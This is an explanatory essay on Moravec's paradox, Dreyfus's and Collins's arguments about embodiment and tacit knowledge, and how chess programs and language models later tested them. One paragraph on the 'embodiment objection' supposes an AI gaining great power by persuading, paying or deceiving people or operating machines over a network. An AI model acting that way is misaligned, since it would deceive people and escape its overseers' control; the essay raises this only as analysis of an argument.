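# Moravec's paradox and embodied skill as a limit on the power of AI

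## What is Moravec's paradox, and how does it bear on the power of AI?

Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines match adults on reasoning tests more easily than they match a small child at perception and movement. It is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, though several other researchers made much the same observation in the 1980s. Moravec (1988) wrote in *Mind Children* that it is "comparatively easy" to bring computers to an adult's level on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. It is a paradox only in the loose sense that it is surprising, because people tend to expect machines to find the same tasks hard or easy as they do.

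The embodiment objection is an argument about the power of AI that builds on Moravec's observation. Programs without bodies now write, reason and do mathematics at a high level, while handling everyday objects has stayed hard for machines. Some people conclude that an AI without bodily skill cannot gain great power over the world, whatever it can do on a screen. This conclusion goes much further than Moravec's observation, and Moravec himself expected the opposite.

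### Reasoning programs and early robots

By 1965 researchers had written programs that could play checkers well, work through calculus problems and prove theorems of logic and geometry, as Moravec (1991) recalls in *The Universal Robot*. These programs belonged to symbolic AI, the dominant approach until the 1980s, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and manipulates them by written rules. A checkers program stores the position as a list of pieces and squares, applies the rules of the game to generate the legal moves, and looks some way ahead. It doesn't have to find the board, recognize the pieces or pick them up, because the programmer has supplied the symbols.

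Researchers ran into trouble when they began connecting such computers to cameras and mechanical arms around 1965. A camera gives a computer an array of numbers, one for the shade of each point, and a good picture takes about a million of them. According to Moravec's *Robots That Rove* (1984), finding a teacup or a screwdriver in that array was so hard that the first programs did not attempt it. They worked with bright cubical blocks on a dark tabletop. Even then, the programs could only "sometimes, with luck" locate a block and grab it, though they ran on more powerful computers than the ones that had handled chess and geometry. The best of them took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and Moravec judged their performance much worse than that of a six-month-old child.

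Shakey, a mobile robot that engineers at the California research institute SRI developed between about 1966 and 1972, was much better at planning than at seeing or moving. It carried a television camera and drove around rooms that contained only clean walls and a few large, smooth blocks. Its planning program, STRIPS, stored the conditions each basic action required and the changes it caused, then chained actions together until the last one produced the goal. If an operator asked for a block to come down off a platform the robot could not climb, STRIPS would plan to find a wedge, push it against the platform, drive up it and push the block off. Moravec still regarded STRIPS as unmatched in 1984. But Shakey's vision program took about an hour to find a block and a ramp in a simple scene, the robot very rarely ran, and it carried out the block-pushing feat only in separate pieces. Moravec,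 who was not a neutral witness because he had worked on a rival machine, complained that Shakey's designers cared about logic and left seeing and control mostly to staff engineers and undergraduates.

The rival machine, the Stanford Cart, was a wheeled platform with a television camera, and a large computer controlled it by radio. Mechanical engineers at Stanford University built it in the early 1960s under a NASA contract to study how people on Earth might steer a lunar rover, according to Moravec's (1980) doctoral thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World*. Unlike a checkers program, the cart could be physically damaged. In October 1973 it toppled off a ramp and battery acid spread throughout its electronics, according to *Stanford Cart*, an online history of the vehicle.

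Moravec wanted the Cart to cross a cluttered room on its own, by sight. At each stop, a sliding mount moved the camera from side to side so that the computer could compare several views and calculate how far away things were. The Cart then planned a path, rolled one metre and repeated the process. Each metre took ten to fifteen minutes. A 20-metre course with three or four swerves around obstacles took about five hours (Moravec 1981, *Rover Visual Obstacle Avoidance*), which was as long as the batteries lasted.

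The slowness came from the need for reliability as well as from weak computers. A journey took about twenty steps, and every one had to succeed. If each step had a 95 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of completing all twenty would be 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. Moravec therefore had to abandon several promising vision methods that were too unreliable when the images were noisy and varied. A theorem-proving program also has to get long chains of steps right, but image noise and changes in lighting do not affect its intermediate results.

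Better machinery did not quickly remove the difficulty. Moravec's next robot, Pluto, had three wheel assemblies that could each steer and drive independently, and his group was surprised to find that nobody knew how to control them. In 1984 Moravec described Pluto as nearly immobile. He reported that a simpler successor, Neptune, crossed a room in under an hour.

By 1991, Carnegie Mellon had produced two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, among the hundred best players in the world, but somebody had to type in the moves. Moravec judged that a robot able to find and move the pieces on an ordinary chessboard would still be complex and unreliable. He roughly estimated that an average computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas of reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception and controlling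 movement. He derived these figures through a chain of estimates starting from the circuitry of the retina, so they are of little use as measurements, but they show the order in which he thought machines would overtake people.

### Minsky, Pinker and Brooks

Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had reached a similar view by trying to build a robot that could play with children's blocks. He describes the project in *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986). In the late 1960s he and his colleague Seymour Papert set out to join a mechanical hand, a television camera and a computer, which took them and their students several years and hundreds of small programs. One program looked for the edges of blocks, and another recognised the hand so that the robot did not mistake it for something else. When the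 vision programs worked badly, the group added programs that checked by touch whether a block was where it seemed to be. They even had to spell out that the robot should not take blocks from the tower to build it higher. In *The World of Blocks*, another section of the book, Minsky writes that if the tower starts to sway, the builder has to guess whether a joint is crooked, the base is weak, the tower is too tall for its width, or the last block came down too hard.

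Marvin Minsky's explanation was that people do not notice the mental machinery behind skills like seeing because it works. "In general, we're least aware of what our minds do best," he wrote. This would account for early AI researchers' misplaced confidence, since they judged the difficulty of a task by how hard it felt, and seeing feels effortless. Moravec argued that such skills run so smoothly because natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to work on seeing and moving, and very little time to work on abstract thought.

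The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the best-known summary of the paradox in *The Language Instinct* (1994), where he wrote that the lesson of thirty-five years of AI research is that "the hard problems are easy ...". This is a little too neat, because Pinker's "easy" problems include common sense and understanding language as well as walking, whereas Moravec's 1988 sentence is about perception and mobility. A machine could become good at common sense and language but remain bad at perception and mobility.

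Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, drew a more radical conclusion. His *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) attacked the symbol system hypothesis, the idea underlying symbolic AI that intelligence consists of operations on symbols. Under this hypothesis, the reasoning part of a system works without regard to what its symbols stand for, and another part, the vision system, must describe the world in the right terms. Brooks objected that no single description is right for every task. In a classic planning exercise, a monkey has to climb on a box to reach some bananas, and the description needs only boxes, bananas and what is above what. That description is useless for judging whether the bananas are rotten.

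Brooks instead proposed the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system's representations must be connected to the physical world through sensors and motors. He argued that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and complete, and a robot can look again instead of consulting a stored map. He built his robots in layers, each of which linked sensing directly to action. One of them, Herbert, wandered around offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks. Its arm began to search when the wheels stopped turning, without any message from another part of the robot that a can was ready, and its hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. A person could therefore hand Herbert a can, and the robot would carry on as if it had found the can itself. Brooks complained that critics kept asking what such robots could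 not do, and answered that it is unfair to say an elephant has no intelligence worth studying because it does not play chess.

Moravec and Brooks agreed on the facts about robots, but Brooks went beyond Moravec's claim that some abilities are harder to build than others. He argued that reasoning becomes fairly simple once a creature can move and sense well enough to survive, and that symbols not grounded in those abilities will not fit the world. He wrote that typed input and output were "no longer of interest". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued similarly since the 1960s that human skill rests on bodily know-how that no set of rules can capture. A program that reasoned very well from text alone would seriously challenge the view that reasoning needs a body, but it would be consistent with Moravec's observation and might even look like a new example of it.

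### Skill that people cannot put into words

These remarks mix two kinds of ability, sensorimotor skill and manipulation. Sensorimotor skill is the ability to sense the world and move in it, with sensing and movement continuously guiding each other. For example, a person carrying a full cup watches the coffee and corrects their hand, which changes what they see next. Manipulation is the part of sensorimotor skill that changes the position or state of objects by physical contact, as in grasping, inserting, folding or using a tool. Dexterity is fine manipulation, especially with the fingers, that adjusts to the object during handling.

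Tacit knowledge, a wider notion, is knowledge that a person uses but cannot put fully into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi summed it up in 1966 as "We can know more than we can tell," and added that no amount of schooling in the theory of the motorcar can replace a driver's skill. The economist David Autor quotes the passage in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014) and argues that it foretold much of the history of computerisation. In symbolic AI, programmers must write down the rules for a task, so they need somebody who can state those rules. Accountants can state many of theirs, but nobody can say in usable detail how to recognise a friend's face or how hard to squeeze a ripe tomato.

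However, much tacit knowledge has little to do with manual skill. Native speakers follow the grammar of their language from early childhood but mostly cannot explain it. So if machines in the 1980s struggled with everything that people know but cannot explain, there could have been two different obstacles. One is that people could not state the rules. The other is that physical tasks involve noise, contact forces, and mistakes that cannot be undone, such as breaking an egg.

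Neural networks offer a way around the first obstacle. A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, loosely inspired by the connections between nerve cells. A training procedure feeds it examples, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this a very large number of times, so nobody has to write the rule that the finished network follows. In 1991, Moravec listed neural nets with expert systems and fuzzy logic as fads that produced simple demonstrations and then stalled on the real problems of seeing and acting. His criticism was true of the networks and computers of that time.

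### The embodiment objection in three premises

Moravec still expected machines to catch up with people, and he took the paradox to describe the order in which their abilities would develop. He expected computer hardware to match even the best-developed parts of human intelligence in less than fifty years, and he thought that work on robots was the fastest way to get there. He also foresaw machines with human motor abilities and superior reasoning that could replace people "in every essential task", including running companies and doing research as well as manual work.

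To get from the paradox to the embodiment objection, a person has to add something. Set out in full, the argument has these premises:

1. Machines lag well behind people in physical skill.
2. The lag will last.
3. A system with this lag cannot gain great power over the world.

If all three premises are true, AI will not gain great power while the lag lasts. Moravec's observation, updated, supports only the premise that a lag exists. The other two need separate evidence, and someone can accept one and reject the other.

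Whether machines now lag behind people depends on the skill. Industrial robots were already spray-painting and spot-welding cars when Moravec wrote in 1991, because conditions on an assembly line barely change. A robot folding a stranger's laundry would have to handle garments that vary in shape and fabric. One could reasonably hold that machines have overtaken people in strength, precision and endurance but are still far behind in dexterity with unfamiliar objects.

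Any forecast of how long the lag in embodied skill will last depends on what causes it. Someone who thinks slow computers are the cause, as Moravec roughly did, will expect the lag to end when computers are fast enough. Someone who thinks that skill requires a living body, or that the necessary experience is very hard to collect, has reason to expect a longer wait. How much the lag limits AI also depends on its length, since a ten-year lag would limit AI for ten years at most.

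The premise about power is more about the rest of the world than about robots, and it could be false even if robots never gained human dexterity. Generals and chief executives exert most of their power by giving instructions, and an AI that could persuade, pay or deceive people, or operate machines over a network, might do the same. But people who do physical work can refuse to do it, and a system that runs on power stations and chip factories depends on whoever maintains them. Part of the disagreement is over what "great power" means. The economy Moravec imagined, which runs without people, would need robots with something like human hands, but an AI that steered an economy in which people still did the physical work might not need them.

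## What did Dreyfus say computers could not do without a body?

Hubert Dreyfus taught philosophy at MIT in the 1960s and later at the University of California, Berkeley. For more than forty years he argued that people cope with everyday life through skill rather than by applying rules, and that rule-based programs would fail at much of what people do without effort. From 1967 he also argued that human skill depends on having a human body. He took these ideas largely from the philosophers Martin Heidegger, Maurice Merleau-Ponty and Ludwig Wittgenstein, and he tested them against particular programs, which few philosophers of the time had looked at closely.

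### The report for RAND

Dreyfus's brother Stuart was a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, and through him RAND hired Dreyfus to evaluate the AI work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon (Brey, 2001). Simon had predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) compared the forecasts with the results. The chess program by Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw had lost its last official game, in October 1960, to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Work on problem solving and translation had also slowed after quick successes on simple tasks. Researchers described the early successes as first steps, and Dreyfus replied that the first man to climb a tree could have claimed progress toward the moon on the same grounds.

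Dreyfus thought people avoid the difficulties that programs run into. One chess player, thinking aloud for Newell and Simon, first noticed that his opponent's rook was undefended and then worked through possible moves. Newell and Simon assumed that an unconscious search had led him to the rook. Dreyfus asked why, if this search worked well, the player would abandon it for slow, conscious calculation, and what, if it worked badly, he would gain from a conscious version of it. He thought the player was vaguely aware of the whole board, as people are of a ticking clock they notice only when it stops, and that this awareness made one part of the board look interesting. His objection to the unconscious search is weaker than it looks, because a rapid unconscious process could be good at suggesting moves and bad at checking them.

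Dreyfus borrowed an example about language from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. A child looks for his toy box and finds it, and then we read, "The box was in the pen." Readers know at once that the pen is a playpen, because they know roughly how big boxes and pens are. Bar-Hillel doubted that anyone could give a computer all the facts of this kind that people know, and Dreyfus added that no machine could search such a list. He made a similar point about betting on horses. A bettor usually considers the horse's age, jockey and past results, but sometimes what matters is that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A program that checks every such possibility never finishes, and if it leaves some out, it will sometimes miss what a person would notice.

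A program that uses a rule to pick out the relevant facts must have another rule to decide whether the first one suits the situation, and so on. Dreyfus argued that people escape this regress because they have needs, which are often vague. Someone feels uneasy, tries things, and finds out what was wrong when something relieves the feeling.

Dreyfus says almost nothing about the body in the 1965 report. He mentions in a footnote that it may be crucial to intelligent behaviour, credits the idea to Merleau-Ponty, and declines to defend it there.

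### What machines would not do

The report sorts intelligent activities by how far Dreyfus thought digital computers could go with them. Rearranged by domain, his forecasts were these:

| Domain | Within reach | Within reach to a small extent | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Nim, tic-tac-toe, checkers | Chess, go | Riddles and other games without definite rules |
| Problem solving | Mazes by trial and error; fully specified puzzles; proofs in areas of mathematics where a mechanical procedure can settle every question | Complex combinatorial problems; proofs in areas with no such procedure | Problems that somebody must first structure by seeing what is relevant |
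| Language | Word-by-word translation | No entry | Translating and understanding ordinary language in context |
| Pattern recognition | Typed pages and other rigid patterns | Complex patterns in noise | Varied or distorted patterns whose members share no fixed list of traits |

Dreyfus later protested that he had never said a computer would not play chess. Passages in the report support both him and his critics. He calls the obstacle in chess practical, since a machine could in principle calculate everything, but he also claims that there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot.

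Most of these forecasts concern programs that apply explicit rules to separate pieces of information. Dreyfus usually called these "digital computers", though he knew that digital computers could also run other kinds of programs. In 1965 he granted that if the brain obeys physics, a digital computer could in principle simulate it, but he set the possibility aside because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take far too long. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) also pointed out that a program can simulate a network of randomly connected neurons without containing any rules of thumb for solving problems. He saw no reason in principle why people could not build an artificial agent with a body, if they used components enough like human ones.

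Dreyfus held that rule-following programs would fail at everything in the right-hand column, however fast the hardware. Between 1967 and 2007 he worked out a narrower claim about computers in general, that a machine without a humanlike body and human needs would not share the human sense of what matters.

### The four assumptions

In 1965 Dreyfus said AI researchers relied on one assumption, that thinking breaks down into simple, definite operations. By 1972 he had divided it into four assumptions. He complained that researchers treated each one as an axiom instead of a hypothesis to test against their results.

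The biological assumption is that the brain processes information in discrete steps, using something like on/off switches. It seemed plausible because a neuron either fires a pulse or does not. Dreyfus replied that the rate of firing might carry the information, rather than each single pulse, in which case the brain works with a continuous quantity, as a slide rule does. The computer pioneer John von Neumann had suspected in 1956 that the nervous system was partly continuous, and physiologists later found that the junctions between neurons add up incoming signals by degrees. AI researchers could easily give up the biological assumption, though, because a program can solve a problem without resembling a brain.

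Newell and Simon's work depended more on the psychological assumption, that the mind works on bits of information according to formal rules. They compared the steps of their General Problem Solver, a program for logic puzzles and similar tasks, with what people said while solving the same problems. Dreyfus noted that the steps matched only one person's account, with five acknowledged exceptions, and only on tasks that people can describe aloud as they work. Newell and Simon then cited such programs as growing evidence for the assumption, though only the assumption made it reasonable to overlook the programs' failures. Dreyfus also rejected the more general argument that the brain must be computing because equations can describe what it does. He pointed out that equations also describe the orbits of the planets, which don't solve equations in order to move.

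The epistemological assumption is weaker than the psychological one and harder to refute. It holds that people can express all knowledge in formal rules, whether or not anyone follows those rules in practice. If so, a program could match people without working the way they do. Dreyfus used the example of a cyclist, who keeps her balance by shifting her weight. A physicist can write a formula relating the curve of her path to her speed, but the cyclist does not use it. The example works well against the psychological assumption but less well here, because a robot could use the formula. His argument from language is stronger. Linguists can write rules for which sentences are grammatical, but using a sentence well depends on the occasion, so a full theory would need rules for applying the rules, and then rules for applying those.

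Finally, the ontological assumption is that the world consists of facts that are independent of one another and of any situation. A digital computer has to receive its information in this form. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Dreyfus and Dreyfus answered the assumption with Wittgenstein's remark that it makes no sense to speak absolutely of the simple parts of a chair. A carpenter, a chemist and a removal firm would divide it up differently. The brothers thought the same mistake lay behind "microworlds", small artificial domains such as the simulated blocks that Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU moved on command. Researchers hoped to enlarge the microworlds and join them together. The brothers argued that the business world or the theatre makes sense only against a background of ordinary human concerns, and that nobody could build that background by adding such domains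 together. Winograd lost faith in the project and began teaching Heidegger in his computer science course at Stanford.

### Why relevance needs a body

Dreyfus argued that intelligence requires a body in a 1967 article, *Why Computers Must Have Bodies in Order to Be Intelligent*, and developed the argument in the later chapters of the 1972 book. There he observed that computers did best at logic and other abilities that philosophers had ranked highest, but did poorly at pattern recognition, which people share with animals. Moravec made a similar observation sixteen years later, but Dreyfus also counted ordinary language among the tasks that were hard for machines.

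Dreyfus, following Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty, held that people see things from the start in terms of what they can do with them. He thought AI researchers were wrong to assume that a person first takes in neutral facts and then works out which ones matter. No list of features covers dentists' chairs, thrones and beanbags, but a person recognises all of them as things to sit on. In the 1979 edition of the book, he remarked that there would be no chairs as we know them if our knees bent backwards like a flamingo's. What counts as a chair therefore depends on how human bodies bend and on the fact that they get tired.

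Dreyfus also thought bodily skill had the flexibility that rules lacked. Someone reaching for a cup in the dark has a rough expectation of how it will feel but no definite prediction for each finger, and each touch changes how they interpret the next. A skill can also pass from one part of the body to another, so someone who has learned to write with a pen can write in wet sand with a toe.

A body and its needs also place a person in a situation, by which Dreyfus meant a setting that already has a purpose for the person in it. In 1965 he gave the example of the phrase "stand near me". A parent who says it to a child in a crowd may mean right beside me, while a scientist at Los Alamos may mean a mile away. Neither needs to define "near", because what they are doing makes the meaning clear enough.

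This explains well why human concepts fit human bodies. It leaves open whether every individual who uses those concepts needs such a body, since one person might learn them from others, as Dreyfus's critics later argued.

### From novice to expert

Dreyfus traced the trust in rules back to Plato. In one dialogue, Socrates asks for a standard for judging whether any action is pious, and Plato held that cooks who go by taste have no knowledge. The Dreyfus brothers contrasted this view with know-how, the ability to do something rather than knowledge of facts or rules about it. In their 1988 article, they describe know-how as knowing what to do in a vast number of special cases. A child who plays with liquids and solids every day for years may learn how they typically behave and how to respond without learning any theory of physics.

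They had set out how people acquire know-how in their 1986 book *Mind over Machine*, which describes five stages. Driving a car was one of their examples:

1. A novice follows rules that mention only features anyone can pick out, such as changing to second gear at ten miles an hour. The novice applies them whatever the traffic or the slope.
2. An advanced beginner also uses cues learned from experience, and changes gear when the engine sounds as if it is racing. It is hard to describe that sound in words, so the learner needs examples.
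3. A competent driver chooses a goal and lets it decide what to attend to. One who is in a hurry watches distances and gaps in the traffic and ignores the passengers' comfort. Having made the choice, the driver also feels responsible for how it turns out.
4. A proficient driver coming to a bend on a wet road feels that the car is going too fast, and then decides whether to brake or just ease off the accelerator.
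5. An expert has the same feeling, and the foot lifts off the accelerator without any decision.

The order matters for AI because people rely on explicit rules mainly when they begin learning a skill. In the 1980s many companies were paying for expert systems, programs whose rules came from interviews with specialists. The brothers argued that specialists who have to state rules fall back on the ones learners use. They therefore expected such programs to reach no more than competence in fields that rely on intuition.

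Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus relied mostly on descriptions of pilots, drivers, chess players and people learning a second language. They also reported a demonstration in which Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, played a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. Kaplan more than held his own. This is good evidence that strong play doesn't need much conscious calculation, but it comes from one player and doesn't rule out unconscious calculation, which Newell and Simon had proposed.

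### Neural networks

Dreyfus was friendlier to neural networks than to symbolic AI. Frank Rosenblatt built an early neural network, the perceptron, in the 1950s, but his approach lost its funding after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a mathematical critique in 1969. Their proofs covered only networks with a single layer of adjustable connections. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart welcomed the revival of the field with multilayer networks in the 1980s, because a network can learn to respond well without anyone supplying a theory of the subject. But they wrote that networks might just be getting "a deserved chance to fail".

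Their doubt was about generalisation, meaning how a network responds to cases that were not in its training. Any set of examples fits many patterns, just as the number sequences in intelligence tests have more than one possible continuation. A network that gives an unexpected answer may therefore have generalised well, but according to a pattern that no person would choose. In 1992 the brothers repeated a possibly apocryphal story about an army project to train a network to detect tanks hidden among trees. The network seemed to succeed until somebody realised that the photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy day, so it had learned to tell a forest with shadows from one without.

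Designers can prevent some of these errors by building a network that can learn only certain kinds of pattern. The brothers objected that the intelligence is then the designer's, and that the network will fail in contexts the designer did not foresee. They suggested that a network might need the brain's size, architecture and initial connections to generalise as people do. To learn from its own experience, without a trainer specifying the right associations, they thought it would also need human needs, desires and emotions, and a humanlike body that could move as ours does and be injured.

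The claim that a computer needs a body depends on that condition. A network can also learn from an enormous record of what people have said and done, which already contains human judgements about relevance. The Dreyfus brothers considered only networks whose trainers specify associations for a particular context, and they expected such networks to be narrow. Their argument doesn't make clear how narrow a network would be if the record covered almost every context that people write about.

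In 2007 Dreyfus published *Why Heideggerian AI Failed and How Fixing It Would Require Making It More Heideggerian*. Some researchers had taken up ideas like his by then, but he judged that they had failed too. Brooks's robots had bodies and did without a stored model of the world, but they responded only to fixed features that their designers had picked out, and they did not learn. Dreyfus therefore concluded that a body was not sufficient.

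Dreyfus saw more promise in the work of Walter Freeman, a Berkeley neuroscientist who recorded activity in the part of a rabbit's brain that handles smell. When a rabbit learned a new odour, its response to familiar odours changed as well. Dreyfus took this to mean that the brain adjusts its whole sense of what matters rather than storing each smell separately. Even with a working model of such a brain, he thought, programmers would also have to model a body very like ours, with its needs, pleasures, pains, ways of moving and cultural background, and he doubted that they could.

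### Objections from AI researchers

The 1965 report angered many AI researchers. Simon resented seeing RAND's name on it, and MIT's researchers enjoyed Dreyfus's loss to their chess program, Mac Hack. Papert replied at length in 1968 with *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He charged that Dreyfus kept treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as evidence that none existed, and that Dreyfus's account of why machines could play checkers but not chess was muddled.

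Papert's complaint is fair about chess, where Dreyfus generalized from the weakness of existing programs to all future ones. It is less fair about the regress of rules, which gives a reason why adding rules should fail. To answer that argument, someone would have to show how a program could find what is relevant. Newell conceded in 1983 that the replies had not engaged with Dreyfus's central objection, but he thought this was because it was a "nonissue" for the field.

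Anthony Oettinger, a Harvard computer scientist who had worked on machine translation, wrote a sympathetic preface to *What Computers Can't Do*, but pointed out that Dreyfus took slow progress as a sign of impenetrable barriers when it might have been normal for hard problems. Oettinger thought that later evidence from AI or the brain sciences might settle the question.

### Collins and the language of a practice

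Harry Collins, a sociologist of science at Cardiff University, agreed with Dreyfus that computers lacked something important but did not think it was a body. In a review of the 1992 edition of Dreyfus's book, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, he discussed the book's example of Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. Madeleine had been blind from birth and had never used her hands. She had learned about the world largely from books that people read to her, and she talked about it fluently.

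Dreyfus had answered that Madeleine still had a body with an inside and an outside, that other people moved it through the world, and that she shared human feelings. Collins thought this conceded most of the argument, because if such a limited body is enough, a person can learn to talk about chairs or tennis without sitting or playing. Collins granted that a community's language reflects its members' bodies, so a society of creatures whose knees bent backward would have different words for furniture. But he held that an individual can learn a community's language by talking with its members, whatever the individual's own physical abilities.

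Collins called the result interactional expertise, meaning mastery of the language of a practice without the ability to carry it out. He had spent decades among physicists who look for gravitational waves, and in 2006 he and a physicist from the field wrote answers to the same technical questions. Nine researchers in the field compared the answers without knowing who had written which. Seven could not tell which were the physicist's, and two took Collins for the physicist. The test was small and covered only written answers, but his claim is about such answers.

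In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to why it stays unspoken. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could explain but don't, because they are keeping a secret or do not realise that the listener lacks it. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like knowing how to balance on a bicycle. Science can in principle describe it, and a machine can have it, even if no human rider could use the description. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, like knowing how to cycle in a particular city's traffic, where people rely on local habits about who gives way. Collins thought machines would fall short on the collective kind, because people acquire it only by living in a society.

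Dreyfus thought that a machine without a humanlike body would misjudge what matters, in conversation as well as in action. Collins thought the obstacle to fluent talk was a lack of immersion in a society's language, and that a machine that somehow had that immersion could talk well about things it could not do. But neither of his human cases is quite comparable to a machine with no body at all. Madeleine could hear, feel and be held, and Collins had a lifetime of ordinary physical experience before he met any physicists.

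## What became of the critics' claims about chess, language and reasoning?

Dreyfus and Collins had to argue from human cases such as Madeleine, because no machine then talked well enough to test either view. Large language models now talk well enough to do so. They are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers, which engineers train mainly to predict the next piece of a text, and they have no bodies or needs. Evidence since 1965 has also tested Dreyfus's forecasts about chess, pattern recognition and problem solving, and some have proved much more accurate than others.

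### Chess

In 1967 Papert organised a group at MIT to challenge Dreyfus to a chess game against Richard Greenblatt's program Mac Hack VI, according to *MacHack Attack*, an online history of the program. Dreyfus lost in 37 moves, according to the database entry *Mac Hack VI (Computer)*. Greenblatt later recalled, in an oral history reproduced in Chess Programming Wiki's *Mac Hack*, that Dreyfus had claimed computers would never be any good at chess. But Dreyfus had written that no program could yet play even amateur chess, and that programs which borrowed human methods of judgement for such games were "doomed to failure".

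The game itself settled little. Dreyfus called himself a rank amateur, according to *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017). Mac Hack drew one game and lost four in its first tournament, after which it had a provisional rating of 1239, the level of a weak club player.

Thirty years later, in May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ over six games. It examined around 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula that its engineers had largely written and tuned by hand. Dreyfus had argued that no such formula could be both precise and usable. Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, what a capture would reveal and who has the initiative, and some of these depend on which pieces are in danger. He concluded that a program would either use a crude definition of danger or get stuck in a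 loop. Deep Blue could play well with imperfect definitions because it searched far enough ahead for many dangers to show up as captures in the moves it examined.

Dreyfus was wrong about chess, although he was right that Simon's ten-year forecast was much too optimistic, since it took forty years. Dreyfus responded to Deep Blue's win by saying that chess is isolated from the rest of human life. But that was just as true in 1965, when he used the failures of chess programs as evidence against AI.

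Later programs play more like the human player Dreyfus described, who "zeroes in" on a promising part of the board before counting out the moves. In 1965 Dreyfus suggested that a person who did the zeroing in and left the counting to a machine would be a formidable opponent. He assumed that the zeroing in would have to come from a person. AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind introduced in 2017, does both. A neural network that has learned by playing against itself proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and a search checks its proposals. DeepMind reported that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, the conventional program it defeated.

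### Pattern recognition and language

Dreyfus also set the limit too low for pattern recognition. He quoted two researchers, Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, who complained that a program could look only for features its programmer had thought of. To recognise a handwritten A, somebody had to tell the program to look for a crossbar. Dreyfus thought this problem was already partly solved, because one program generated its own features. He was more concerned that programs checked patterns rigidly, while people recognised them flexibly. Neural networks with many layers find their own features. As training reduces the error, the early layers come to respond to edges and patches of texture, and later layers to larger shapes. After 2012 such networks quickly overtook hand-designed programs at labelling photographs. They showed that digital computers could recognise varied and distorted patterns,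 which Dreyfus had denied. Much of their success came from learning features, though he had not seen finding features as the main obstacle.

AI models still had some odd gaps in ability in 2025. A point-light display shows a person as a few dots, and people recognise the figure at a glance. *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported that Google's Gemini 2.0, which takes images as well as text, did not recognise such figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better, but a slight rotation could still make it fail, and one model described a rotated figure as a constellation. The improvement between the two versions suggests a shrinking weakness more than a fixed limit, and Kadambi and colleagues expected further progress.

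Dreyfus's forecast about language failed more completely. By 1965, five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation with little success, and he classed the use of ordinary language as "totally intractable" for digital computers. One of his reasons was that the meaning of a word depends on its context and the meaning of the context depends on its words, so a machine that needs definite meanings has nowhere to start.

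Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, get around the circle by settling the meanings of all the words gradually. The network represents each word as a long list of numbers and revises the lists over many layers, so no word needs a final meaning before the others have one. In each layer, an operation called attention sets how much each word draws on the words before it. The network computes a "query" for the word it is revising and a "key" for each of the others, and multiplies the query by each key to get a score. It converts the scores into weights that add up to one by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. If the scores for "pen" in Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen are 2 for "box", 1 for "in" and 0 for "the", the weights are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent, and the network updates "pen" with information from the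 other words in those proportions. Training sets the numbers that produce queries and keys, so nobody has to write a rule about when the size of a box matters.

Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, defends much of Dreyfus's philosophy but grants that the attention mechanism in language models can pick out relevant features without an endless regress of rules for finding what is relevant, and that history proved Dreyfus "partially wrong on the engineering". People can now hold long conversations with language models on almost any subject. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, cite experiments in which language models passed the Turing test, where a judge chats by text and has to tell a machine from a person. They take this as proof that the statistical structure of a huge body of text is enough to produce convincing language.

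### Common sense

Bar-Hillel's playpen example was about common sense, which he thought would require an impossible list of facts. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of similar cases, the Winograd Schema Challenge. In one of its best-known sentences, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big. A reader has to say what "it" refers to, and the answer changes if "big" becomes "small". By 2019, language models given some extra training on such sentences were getting more than 90 per cent right.

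The result undermines the argument that somebody would have to write the facts down. It is weaker evidence that models have common sense in general, because a model can sometimes pick the right answer from which words usually go together. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) tested models' knowledge about the body and found that even the best performed poorly, especially on visual questions that involved spatial reasoning. Models trained on images as well as text had no clear advantage over the text-only models they were built from.

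### Mathematics and open-ended research

Early claims about AI in mathematics deserved Dreyfus's scorn. The cybernetician W. R. Ashby had praised a geometry program's proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, saying that the greatest mathematicians of two thousand years had missed it. Dreyfus pointed out that the proof was already credited to Pappus, around 300 AD.

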